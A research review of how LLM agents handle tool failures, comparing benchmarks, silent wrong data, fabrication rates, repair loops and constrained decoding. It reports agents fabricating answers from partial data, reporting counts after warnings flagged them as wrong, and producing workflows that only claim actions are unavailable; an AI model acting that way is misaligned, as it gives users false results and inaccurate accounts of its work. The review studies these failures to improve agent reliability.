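Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, also found that a higher recovery rate did not mean more completed tasks. They tested scripted agents that contain no LLM. On 1,000 test tasks, a simple script and a script that repairs faulty arguments both succeeded in 25.0% of cases, but the recovery rate was zero for the first and 25.0% for the second. The benchmark counts a recovery when a task succeeds after the agent has met at least one injected fault, and averages this over all tasks. The simple script completed 49.9% of the timeout tasks with no recoveries, so by this definition none of its successful runs had met a fault. The repair script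 completed 50.2%, and all of its successful runs had met one. Sigdel and Baral do not explain this difference.

The scoring rules also define a "time to recovery", the number of steps from the first fault to the next successful tool call. Any successful call ends the count, even one that contributes nothing to the task.

Other recovery rates leave out faults that the system didn't detect. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems of cooperating agents, each running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. The paper reports how often a system repaired the immediate fault and how often it went on to complete the task, and uses the gap between the two rates to show where local repair was not enough. This comparison directly tests the hidden premise, but both rates are calculated only over runs in which the system detected a problem and reacted.

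Jia and colleagues instructed the judging agent in one system to trust another agent's work unconditionally, then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the judge usually accepted the errors without starting a repair, and the system completed only 6.32% of the tasks that it could do without faults. With DeepSeek-V3, which often disregarded the instruction, it completed 70.61%. A repair rate for GPT-5 would cover only the few runs in which the judge objected. Jia and colleagues also report how often each system reacted at all and how many tasks it completed overall, so their results include the runs that a repair rate leaves out.

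### How common the problem is

Many benchmarks check results. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o live on tasks such as booking the cheapest flight, and graded the final database with fixed rules. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents built on Reflexion, which adds self-criticism, from 35 of 52. These counts include only explicit errors, so they leave out incomplete data, which could still lower the success rate.

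*Bench2Robust* (2026) adds explicit errors and silent corruptions to existing benchmarks and scores task success where the task is still solvable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) scores answer accuracy and uses clean runs as an upper bound. Sachin Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026) checks files and issues in a GitLab installation, along with the agent's required reads and final response. *When Tools Fail* uses a recovery rate that ignores final task success, but reports task success alongside it.

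| Evaluation | Model | Faults | What counts as success | Would right steps with a wrong result pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bholani | Simulated | Loud (outages) | Rerouting or open escalation | Yes |
| Babu and Agrawal, main experiment | Simulated | Loud | Expected answer and task criteria | No, but a wrong result could hardly arise |
| Sigdel and Baral | None (scripted agents) | Loud | Final state and minimum numbers of calls | No where a task checks the state; possibly where it only counts calls |
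| *When Tools Fail* | Live, including GPT-5.5 | Loud and quiet | A valid recovery step; separately, task success | Yes on recovery; no on task success |
| Jia and colleagues | Live (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3) | Loud and quiet | Repair of the fault; separately, task success | Yes on repair; no on task success |
| Aayush Gupta, ReliabilityBench | Live (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o) | Loud and quiet | Final database state | No, though a false message to the user would |
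| *Bench2Robust* | Live | Loud and quiet | Task success in solvable cases | No |
| *Beyond Function Calling* | Live | Several tool hazards | Accuracy of the answer | No |
| Sachin Gupta, AgentFaultBench | Live, including GPT-4o mini | Injected tool errors | Final state, required steps and final response | No |

Eight of the nine evaluations have at least one score that a wrong result would lower, at least on some tasks, so it would be unfair to claim that benchmarks of agent recovery usually ignore the answer. But the scores that describe the recovery itself often give little information about the answer. An agent can do well on Bholani's correctness, the recovery rate in *When Tools Fail*, Jia and colleagues' local repair rate, ToolMisuseBench's time to recovery or the Strands score without delivering anything true. The nine are not a random sample. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists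 several more, including ParaRecover, which tests whether agents can locate and recover from errors in parallel tool calls, and CRITICTOOL, which tests whether models can criticise their own tool calls.

A "no" in the last column is weaker evidence when the task does not depend on what the tools return. One sample task in ReliabilityBench is to book a meeting called "Review" at 09:00 on a given date. The request contains everything the agent has to write, so a corrupted read can hardly affect the result. In AgentFaultBench, the prompt supplies the expected text of the issue and the report. End-state grading can catch the effects of wrong data only if the correct entry depends on what the tools return, as when an agent has to find the cheapest flight.

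### What control-flow tests are good for

A test of the steps can run thousands of times without a live model and give the same result each time. ToolMisuseBench replays each fault exactly from a fixed seed, so a developer who changes one retry rule knows that any change in the score comes from that rule. With live models, small differences in score are hard to interpret. In one of Aayush Gupta's comparisons, agents passed 93.75% of 80 runs with rate-limit errors and 96.25% of 80 runs with mixed faults, a difference of two runs.

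Simulation also lets researchers test the orchestrator separately from the model. When Babu and Agrawal allowed a single recovery attempt, their orchestrator completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for full replanning and 85.3% for retrying. With five attempts, all three completed at least 99%. Removing the component that classifies failures lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%. The tools and tasks were the same throughout, so these differences very likely come from the choice of remedy. A live model's own mistakes would make them much harder to see.

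Some failures are entirely in the steps. A developer can find and fix LangGraph's missing notification, or an orchestrator that pays a supplier twice or retries forever, without knowing how good the model is. A control-flow test is probably the right tool for such faults.

Cost is a weaker argument than it may seem. At December 2024 prices, Aayush Gupta's 480 main runs on GPT-4o cost $9.77, and the 480 on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.12. But those tasks took only a few tool calls each, and long tasks on the strongest models cost far more.

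Besides the missing check on the answer, the main limit is that the same people often write both the faults and the remedies. Babu and Agrawal's seven kinds of fault correspond closely to rows in their orchestrator's table of remedies, and they acknowledge that the tasks may favour their design. A high score then shows that the orchestrator handles the failures its designers expected. Adding a few unexpected failures need not take much work, because the experiment that exposed the silent failures kept the simulated tools and the 100-task format and mainly changed the values the tools returned.

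## Tool errors the agent can see and wrong data it cannot

Replacing an error message with a wrong value changes what a test measures. If the invoice read times out, the agent knows it has no data, and the test measures its control flow, meaning whether it retries sensibly, loops, switches source or stops. If the read returns five of the eight invoices with a success code, the agent has no error to respond to. Rules about retries and refusals never apply, so the run will usually satisfy C by default. The test then mostly measures whether the agent notices that invoices are missing, and S fails if it doesn't.

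### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied wrong data using a calculator that returned wrong results without reporting an error. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 generated problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with the calculator's output. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, and some became far less accurate than they were without a calculator.

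A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%. But a model can check a calculator by redoing the sum, and the models were better at rejecting wrong outputs on problems they could solve unaided. An agent cannot recompute missing records in this way, for example when it receives only five of eight invoices.

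### How often agents notice a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared visible errors with wrong data in the same multi-step tasks. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments (a file system, a trading account, a travel booking service and others) run as ordinary Python programs. In each run, an injector caused either one loud fault (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or one quiet fault (a corrupted value). The corrupted value kept its type and format, but a number might be off by 20% to 60%, or a list might lack an item. The injector changed only what the agent read, so the environment stayed correct.

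The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it acts, and an "instruct" model from the same family, which does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Including clean runs, repetitions and a second set of runs for one pair, there were 1,920 trials. The planned fault never occurred in 226 of them, which left 1,694 to analyse.

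An LLM judge read what the agent wrote after the affected call and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials had faults. It agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones. The three loud faults were within a point of one another, although they call for quite different responses. In clean runs where the call had succeeded, agents still reported a problem 26.8% of the time, so some of the 58.8% are probably complaints that had nothing to do with the corrupted value. Suppose that such complaints are just as common in faulted runs and independent of real detections. Then the share *d* of quiet faults that agents really detect satisfies

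0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. The same correction gives 0.88 for loud faults, so on this assumption agents detect loud faults about twice as often as quiet ones.

The study also tested a prompt instruction, for the Claude pair only, to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A similar warning had helped the models Sun and colleagues tested, but those models only had to judge one output. Noticing an anomaly in the middle of a longer plan may well be harder.

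Reasoning did not help agents notice faults either. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models changed their next action more often than their instruct counterparts, by 10.4 percentage points, but noticed fewer faults, by 9.3 points. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, which is within the noise. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and not statistically significant for DeepSeek. This difference may be partly an artefact of the scoring, because an agent that spotted a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing, and reasoning models may do this more often.

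Kaynar and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with this finding. When they removed step-by-step reasoning from their four agents, the share of runs that ended in fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase for every model, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. The two findings can both be true, because a given model may do better when it can think before acting, even if models trained to reason at length notice no more than related models without that training.

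### Why the end state can look intact

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* counts a run as recovered if every field of the final environment state matches the state that the same model reached in a separate clean run. This measure is noisy because two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three other models.

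| Condition | Treated as a problem | End state matches a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Agents let 41% of the corrupted values pass, but they still reached the expected state about as often as they did without a fault.

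The main reason is that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it tells the user, and the environment state does not record that. In the invoice task, the agent writes nothing to the accounts database, so the database is the same whether the agent reports 4,000 or 2,600, and both runs would count as fully recovered. The error would reach the database only if the agent then wrote something based on it, for instance by paying the supplier 2,600.

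Noise may hide some damage as well. The clean runs' 63.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 53.1% to 73.2%, so a loss of several points would be hard to see. A match shows only that the fault made no difference to the state, so a faulted run can match its clean run even when the model did the task wrong in both.

By this measure, agents that treated the result as a problem recovered more often within each type of fault, but the evidence weakened once the analysis also allowed for differences between models. With all faults combined, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of runs where they didn't. The combined comparison is misleading because the corrupted value was both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least likely to disturb the end state.

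### What agents do with partial data

Kaynar and colleagues graded answers against the ground truth, so a wrong total counts against the agent even if it writes nothing. Their test bed is called RetryRealistic. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did each task three times under every fault that could apply to it, which gives these results for the 2,100 faulted runs:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
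|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

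These four agents fabricate in 6.1% of runs with locked databases and 38.3% of runs with partial data, so the rate an evaluator reports for them depends on which of these faults the evaluator injects.

The 38.3% rate probably underestimates how often partial data leads to fabrication, because the 324 runs it covers include the 84 that the fault left unchanged and 17 in which the fault never occurred. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

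Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often in runs with more retries, although one might expect more fabrication after several retries have failed and the step limit is close. On persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call at most once, 11.9% of runs with two retries, and 7.0% of runs with three or more. Part of this decline comes from how they grouped the runs. Partial and malformed data arrive as successful calls, so runs with those faults have no visible failure to retry and almost always fall into the first group. Without those runs, the published rates imply a fabrication rate of roughly 14% for that group, which makes the decline much gentler.

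In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact without questioning it and builds its answer on it, like the agent that reported 2,600. Repeating the call would not have helped, because partial data persists in this test bed. The agent would have had to suspect the data and look somewhere else.

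They then ran an experiment to check that the data was responsible and not, say, the tool or the moment of failure. In 27 tasks they kept the injection point, the tool and the persistence of the fault the same and changed only what came back:

| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
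| A denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is the best evidence in the study that the content of the reply causes fabrication. Replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by 19 points and raised correct answers by almost as much, while honest failures barely changed. So when the agents saw an error, they mostly got the data another way.

That makes the 78.1% of honest failures under "permission denied" look less like an effect of the error message. In that fault the operating system locks the file itself, so other tools cannot read it either. The agents probably failed honestly so often because they had nowhere else to go. (When Kaynar and colleagues let agents unlock the file, DeepSeek-V4 went on to solve most of those tasks.)

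The benefit of a visible error also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B fabricated nearly as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

Telling agents to be honest helped only when they could see the fault. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but on partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that reports 2,600 from partial data is following the instruction, as far as it can tell.

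### Does the fault matter more than the model?

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. They support this by comparing how much of the variance in fabrication each factor explains. Each run scores 1 if it ended in fabrication and 0 if not. Since 17.3% of runs score 1, the total variance is 0.173 × 0.827 ≈ 0.143. A factor's share is the variance between its group averages divided by this total. The share is 0.00545 / 0.143 ≈ 0.038 for the four models, and Kaynar and colleagues report 0.061 for the nine faults.

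The second share is 1.6 times the first, but together they account for only about 10% of the variance. Individual runs would therefore be hard to predict even if the model and the fault were both known. The rest of the variance comes from other sources, such as the task, chance, and the way particular models react to particular faults.

The ranking also depends heavily on one fault, partial data. Going by the published rates, it accounts for about three quarters of the variance in fabrication explained by fault type. Among the other eight faults, the type explains only about 1% of the variance. For correct answers the order reverses, with the model explaining about 17% of the variance and the fault about 13% by the same calculation. These shares also depend on which models and faults the experimenters included. A more varied set of models would have raised the models' share, and a second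 or third quiet fault would probably have raised the faults' share.

The experiment that changed only the tool's reply still directly supports a narrower claim, that agents fabricate much more when a fault returns plausible wrong data than when it returns an error.

### Wrong data that common sense can catch

*When Tools Fail* tested stronger models on a benchmark called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. Each fault is either explicit or implicit (loud or quiet, in the terms used here) and either transient or permanent. Three quarters of the tasks offer a way around the failed tool. In the rest, an agent facing a permanent fault passes only if it stops and says so.

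Nine models worked under two prompts. The standard prompt did not mention failures. The other warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data, asked the agent to consider whether values were reasonable, and told it to stop and report if no available tool could do a necessary step. Without a fault, the three models below completed between 70% and 77% of tasks under the standard prompt. With faults, their success rates were:

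| Model | Prompt | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Quiet, transient | Quiet, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| | Warning | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| | Warning | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Standard | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| | Warning | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 19.8% |

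GPT-5.5 averaged 31.2% over the four faults with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning.

The quiet faults in ToolMaze are designed to be noticeable. An LLM wrote the wrong values under a rule that they must be detectable with common sense, without outside checks. Its instructions suggested negative prices, a count of ten next to an empty list, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. With the standard prompt, strong models failed most of these tasks, even though a careful reader would have seen that something was wrong.

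This probably explains why a warning helped so much here but didn't help with partial data in RetryRealistic. A prompt can get an agent to recheck a negative price, but the agent still can't tell that three invoices are missing from a list that looks complete.

Some of the improvement is unrelated to detection, however. On the tasks with no alternative route, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under a loud, permanent fault rose from 9% to 60%, even though the error message appeared under both prompts. The standard prompt included an instruction to complete every sub-task and did not mention stopping, so the second prompt also gave the agent one of ToolMaze's grading rules.

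The choice of measure can affect results as much as the choice of fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested a software layer that adds guidance to explicit errors. On ToolMaze, the layer raised the pass rate for those errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which were scored by whether end states agreed.

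Training may help too. In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 examples of tasks in which something changes midway. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 32.28 on ToolMaze's combined metric, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.19 under the standard prompt. But Gemini scored 52.95 when warned to expect trouble.

### When something flags the wrong data

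If agents respond to errors but overlook wrong values, other software could find the wrong values and raise an error. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) did this for ToolMaze in *Outcome Monitors*. Their program learns from clean runs which properties results normally have, such as a positive price. When a result breaks the pattern, the program attaches a note that names the broken property and lists other tools that could do the step. On 80 of the harder tasks with quiet faults, the completion rate for two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models rose from 10.9% to 28.1% with these notes. The gain disappeared when the notes kept the warning but left out the list of tools.

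*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested newer models on faults that nobody could spot by reading the reply. The agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions, and the catalogue returns only a count. Under a fault, the server ignores a condition or otherwise miscounts, reports success, and gives the same wrong number every time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0%. On the same tasks without a fault, Sol was right 98.6% of the time.

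Such faults also occur outside test benches. The same study sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 real APIs, and 11 of them answered at least one such mistake with wrong or incomplete data and no error. In some cases, the counts they returned were up to 691 times too large. Singh and Gopalan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, counted 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools.

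Extra queries can expose an ignored condition. For any two conditions A and B, the counts *N* must satisfy

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

For example, the number of paid March invoices plus the number of unpaid March invoices must equal the total number of March invoices. If the system ignores the condition about payment, it returns 8 for all three counts, so the paid and unpaid invoices add up to 16 instead of 8.

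When the orchestrator ran this check and warned the agent that a count had failed it, Sol's rate of wrong answers fell to 11.3%, but Terra's fell only to 53.9% and Luna's rose slightly, to 63.2%. The average for seven open-weight models fell from 74.0% to 70.1%, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but still reported the count.

Adding another line to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" lowered the open-weight average to 18.2%. The missing list of tools in Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiment suggests something similar. A warning seems to work when the agent also has an acceptable next step, such as another tool to try or permission to give no number. This may be why agents handle ordinary visible errors comparatively well, since a timeout leaves them with no number to report, whereas a flagged count is still available to report.

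For models released after GPT-5.6, the closest evidence concerns mistakes in the agent's own work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents 20 requests in a row on the same software project. Hidden tests checked each change, but the agent never saw the results, so a bug from one request became wrong input to the next without a visible error. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of individual requests but left the whole project passing its tests in only 66.7% of attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 75.2% and 53.2%.

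No tool failed in these runs, so the figures do not measure recovery from tool faults, but the agents behaved much as they do with quiet faults. Each of the ten models eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When Cuadron and Gupta followed each failed request with a message saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair attempt, the average share of completed projects rose from 51% to 59%.

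## Repairing malformed outputs and getting their content right

A parser can detect broken JSON without having the right answer to compare it with, so malformed text is much easier to detect than a missing invoice. But parsing a repaired version doesn't check whether its content is correct. When the model wrote the malformed text, the orchestrator can prompt it to try again, and the second version may parse and still have the wrong content.

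Suppose the user now wants the agent to save the March invoices as a record in the accounts system. The record must contain a list of the invoices, their total and the month, in that order, and the total must be a number. The agent has read all eight invoices correctly, so any total other than 4,000 is a mistake in writing or repairing the record.

### The repair loop

Most repair loops work roughly like this:

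1. The orchestrator parses the model's text. If the parser can't read it, the orchestrator goes straight to step 3.
2. A validator compares the parsed record with the schema. It looks for missing fields, wrong types, values outside a permitted list or range, and text that doesn't match a required pattern. If it finds no errors, the orchestrator accepts the record.
3. The orchestrator sends the errors back to the model, preferably with the original request and the schema.
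4. The model writes a new version, which returns the loop to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, the orchestrator gives up, falls back on another method or escalates to a person.

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested such a loop on three small models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B. Each model turned 320 clinical scenarios into records with diagnosis codes, procedure codes and doses. Of the 960 records, 89.0% were valid in format on the first try, 97.0% after one repair and 99.0% after two. A third attempt repaired nothing more. Nearly all the rejected records used a notation the schema didn't permit, such as BD instead of BID for "twice daily". Shen did not measure whether the records were clinically correct.

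Two of the schema's rules could cause a repair to make a record worse. The fields for whether allergy and drug-interaction checks took place accept only "true". A model that writes "false" because nobody checked gets an error, and the obvious way to clear it is to write "true". The schema also permits only five dosage units, and one of the ten records that stayed invalid gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which isn't among them. Writing "mg" would have passed validation but changed the dose, so it was better for the loop to fail and leave the record to a person.

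In the invoice task, suppose the model reaches its length limit after listing five invoices. The record has no closing brackets and no total, so the parser rejects it. If the orchestrator sends back only the broken text and the error message, the model may close the list and fill in 2,600, the sum of those five invoices. The orchestrator then saves a valid record that has the wrong total and no longer shows that the original output was cut off.

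*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), which tests agents on tools whose schemas have changed, reports that some repairs were cut off in longer conversations until the researchers raised the length limit to 512 tokens. The repair prompt also instructs the model to infer every required field from the conversation, even if the rejected call was empty. That is reasonable when the user has supplied the values, but otherwise it encourages the model to guess. The benchmark compares the repaired call with the correct one, so a wrong guess lowers the score, but an orchestrator in ordinary use has no correct call to compare with.

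Some systems limit what a repair may change:

- The prompt for format repairs in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) requires the model to preserve the content character for character, apart from changes that valid JSON strictly needs.
- In *ContractRL* (2026), the model proposes small patches, such as adding or replacing one field. A patch that doesn't apply uses up an attempt, and the call does not run.
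- *PEARL* (2026) repairs graphs of scientific reasoning with fixed rules and logs every operation. If a repair would require an inference that the source doesn't support, the program records a failure.

The rule in *PEARL* would have prevented the 2,600, since the broken record doesn't show that there are only five invoices. Prompting the model to preserve the content is weaker protection, because the model may not comply.

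Many workflows have no such loop. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect LLMs to email, databases and other services. Using a deliberately conservative method, they could trace error handling back to a model's output in only 684. Most of the error handling they found in the templates consisted of local settings, such as retrying a step or continuing after an error. They warn that an invoice workflow might write an incomplete amount into a database.

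### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed text instead of repairing it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*). The decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token in *A* is

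*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *A*

Suppose the model starts to write the total as 4,000, with a comma. JSON doesn't permit commas inside numbers, so without the constraint the parser would reject the record and somebody would notice. With the constraint, the decoder permits the comma after the 4, because a comma may also separate the total from the next field. It then forbids the zeros, because a field name has to come next. The model goes on to write the month, and the record is valid with a total of 4. (A model with much experience of JSON would probably leave out the comma.)

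The constraint can also make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have reported a failure. Suppose the agent couldn't read the invoices, and the model gives a probability of 0.97 to a quotation mark that would open the word "unavailable", 0.02 to the digit 2 and 0.01 to the digit 0. The total must be a number, so the decoder removes the quotation mark. The probability of the digit 2 rises to 0.02 / 0.03, or about 67%, and the model has to make up a total. A schema that permits an empty total avoids this, much as permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped agents with unreliable counts.

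Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the effect of constrained decoding on content. Their benchmark gives a model a source text, a question and a schema, and compares each value in the model's JSON with a reference answer. They ran three models on 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the model's provider enforcing it as well. Invalid JSON scores zero for accuracy, so dividing accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives the accuracy of the valid ones:

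| Model | Valid JSON | Accurate values, all outputs | Accurate values, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement made the two Gemini models' outputs valid more often, but the valid outputs were about as accurate as before. The small gains in overall accuracy came almost entirely from having more valid outputs. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON less often with enforcement, which Singh and colleagues do not explain. They also cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, in which simple constrained decoding pushed models towards valid but worse text. The results for these three models show little sign of that, though a small effect could easily go undetected in 115 transcripts.

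On shorter written sources, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time with no enforcement, so there were almost no invalid outputs for constrained decoding to fix. But only 82.5% of its values matched the reference, and only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. These figures understate its accuracy somewhat, because the benchmark counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American".

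### Valid outputs that do the wrong thing

*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) studied an IBM product that turns a plain-language request into an automated workflow, such as one that finds and closes cloud security groups on certain ports. The product's repair loop starts with a checker, which confirms that every building block in the workflow exists and has inputs of the right type. Simple code fixes what errors it can, then a model writes patches for the rest, by default at most twice.

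Wrenn and colleagues ran 29 real requests eight times on each of six models. With the newer of two versions of the product, 74.1% to 97.8% of runs produced a structurally valid workflow, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged three valid workflows per request, and a request counted as satisfied if at least two of them did what the user had asked. Although the judge saw only valid workflows, the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, satisfied just 16 of the 29 requests (55.2%).

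gpt-oss-120b had the highest structural success rate, 97.8%, but came last on content, satisfying 2 of 29 requests. It often wrote a workflow containing only a comment that the required actions were unavailable. Such a workflow counts as a structural success whether the comment is an honest report of failure or a false statement. With the older version of the product, the same model satisfied 7 requests at a structural success rate of 82.8%, so a team that checked only validity would have seen the newer version as an improvement.

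The 55.2% is tentative because Wrenn and colleagues have not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. But recognising the stubs as failures doesn't require fine judgement, since a workflow containing only a comment can't close a security group. Another limitation is that the six models were well short of the best available in late 2026.

In a tool call, the equivalent mistake is an argument with the right type but the wrong value. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell et al., 2025) studies these mistakes with a test called FuncBenchGen. The agent must find the value of one variable by calling functions in the right order, because each function needs values that other functions return. Every value is a random three-digit number. If the agent passes a wrong input, the function returns a random number instead of an error.

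The researchers logged every faulty call by seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 made 6,054 of them. None named a nonexistent function or had the wrong number of inputs. In 79.6% of them, the model supplied a value for a variable before finding out what the value was. In the other 20.4%, it had already found the value but used a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most format errors, but these were only 2.6% of its faulty calls. A repair loop that starts when a call violates the schema would therefore have missed almost every mistake in this test.

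GPT-5 improved more when each function's reply also listed all the values the agent had found so far. Its success rate on tasks with five required calls rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list added no new information and even repeated wrong values from earlier mistakes, so GPT-5 had apparently been losing track of values already in its history. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

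*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote tool calls for test scenarios. Two LLM judges from different companies both identified wrong values as the most common argument fault, four to five times as common as the next.

### When the model itself is damaged

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, measured how often agents recover from their own malformed calls. They simulated a memory error by flipping two bits in a randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of stored numbers that make up a model, and left the error in place for the whole run. They counted a recovery only if the agent wrote a malformed call and still completed the user's task correctly, which is much stricter than counting successful retries.

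Qwen3.6-27B recovered in 24.4% of such runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 25.9% and Granite 4.1-30B in 3.3%. Some agents noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's schema and found the mismatch. No agent recovered after a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit, because the benchmark ended the run at that point.

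The rates look less poor beside those of the undamaged models, which completed only 56.0%, 51.0% and 32.0% of the same benchmark's tasks. Undamaged models would probably also repair their calls more often, since here the damaged model had to correct its own mistakes. The Qwen3.8 figures are slightly inconsistent. If 61.4% of its faulted runs had a malformed call and 25.9% of those recovered, at most 54.5% of all faulted runs could have succeeded, but Rubey and colleagues report 57.0%. This may be because they describe the 61.4% as a share of runs in one place and a share of tool calls in another.

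Some damaged runs contained no malformed calls. The model's text was fluent and its actions would have passed a validator, but it misread a number or changed a transaction without good reason.

### Right content marked wrong

Strict parsers also reject correct content. Shen's validator may have rejected many correct records because "BD" and "BID" mean the same thing. A lookup table that replaces one abbreviation with the other would be safer than asking a model to rewrite the record, because the table can't alter the dose. Evaluations have the same problem when a grader requires a specific format, as when AgentFaultBench failed runs for missing JSON.

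Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, looked for such cases before running their main experiment. In their benchmark, a model edits a document and then, in a separate session, reverses the edit. A perfect model would restore the original. Each of the 52 kinds of document, from recipes to accounting ledgers, has a parser that extracts the content and scores how much of it survived. The recipe parser, for example, should treat 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal and penalise a change from 200 g to 800 g.

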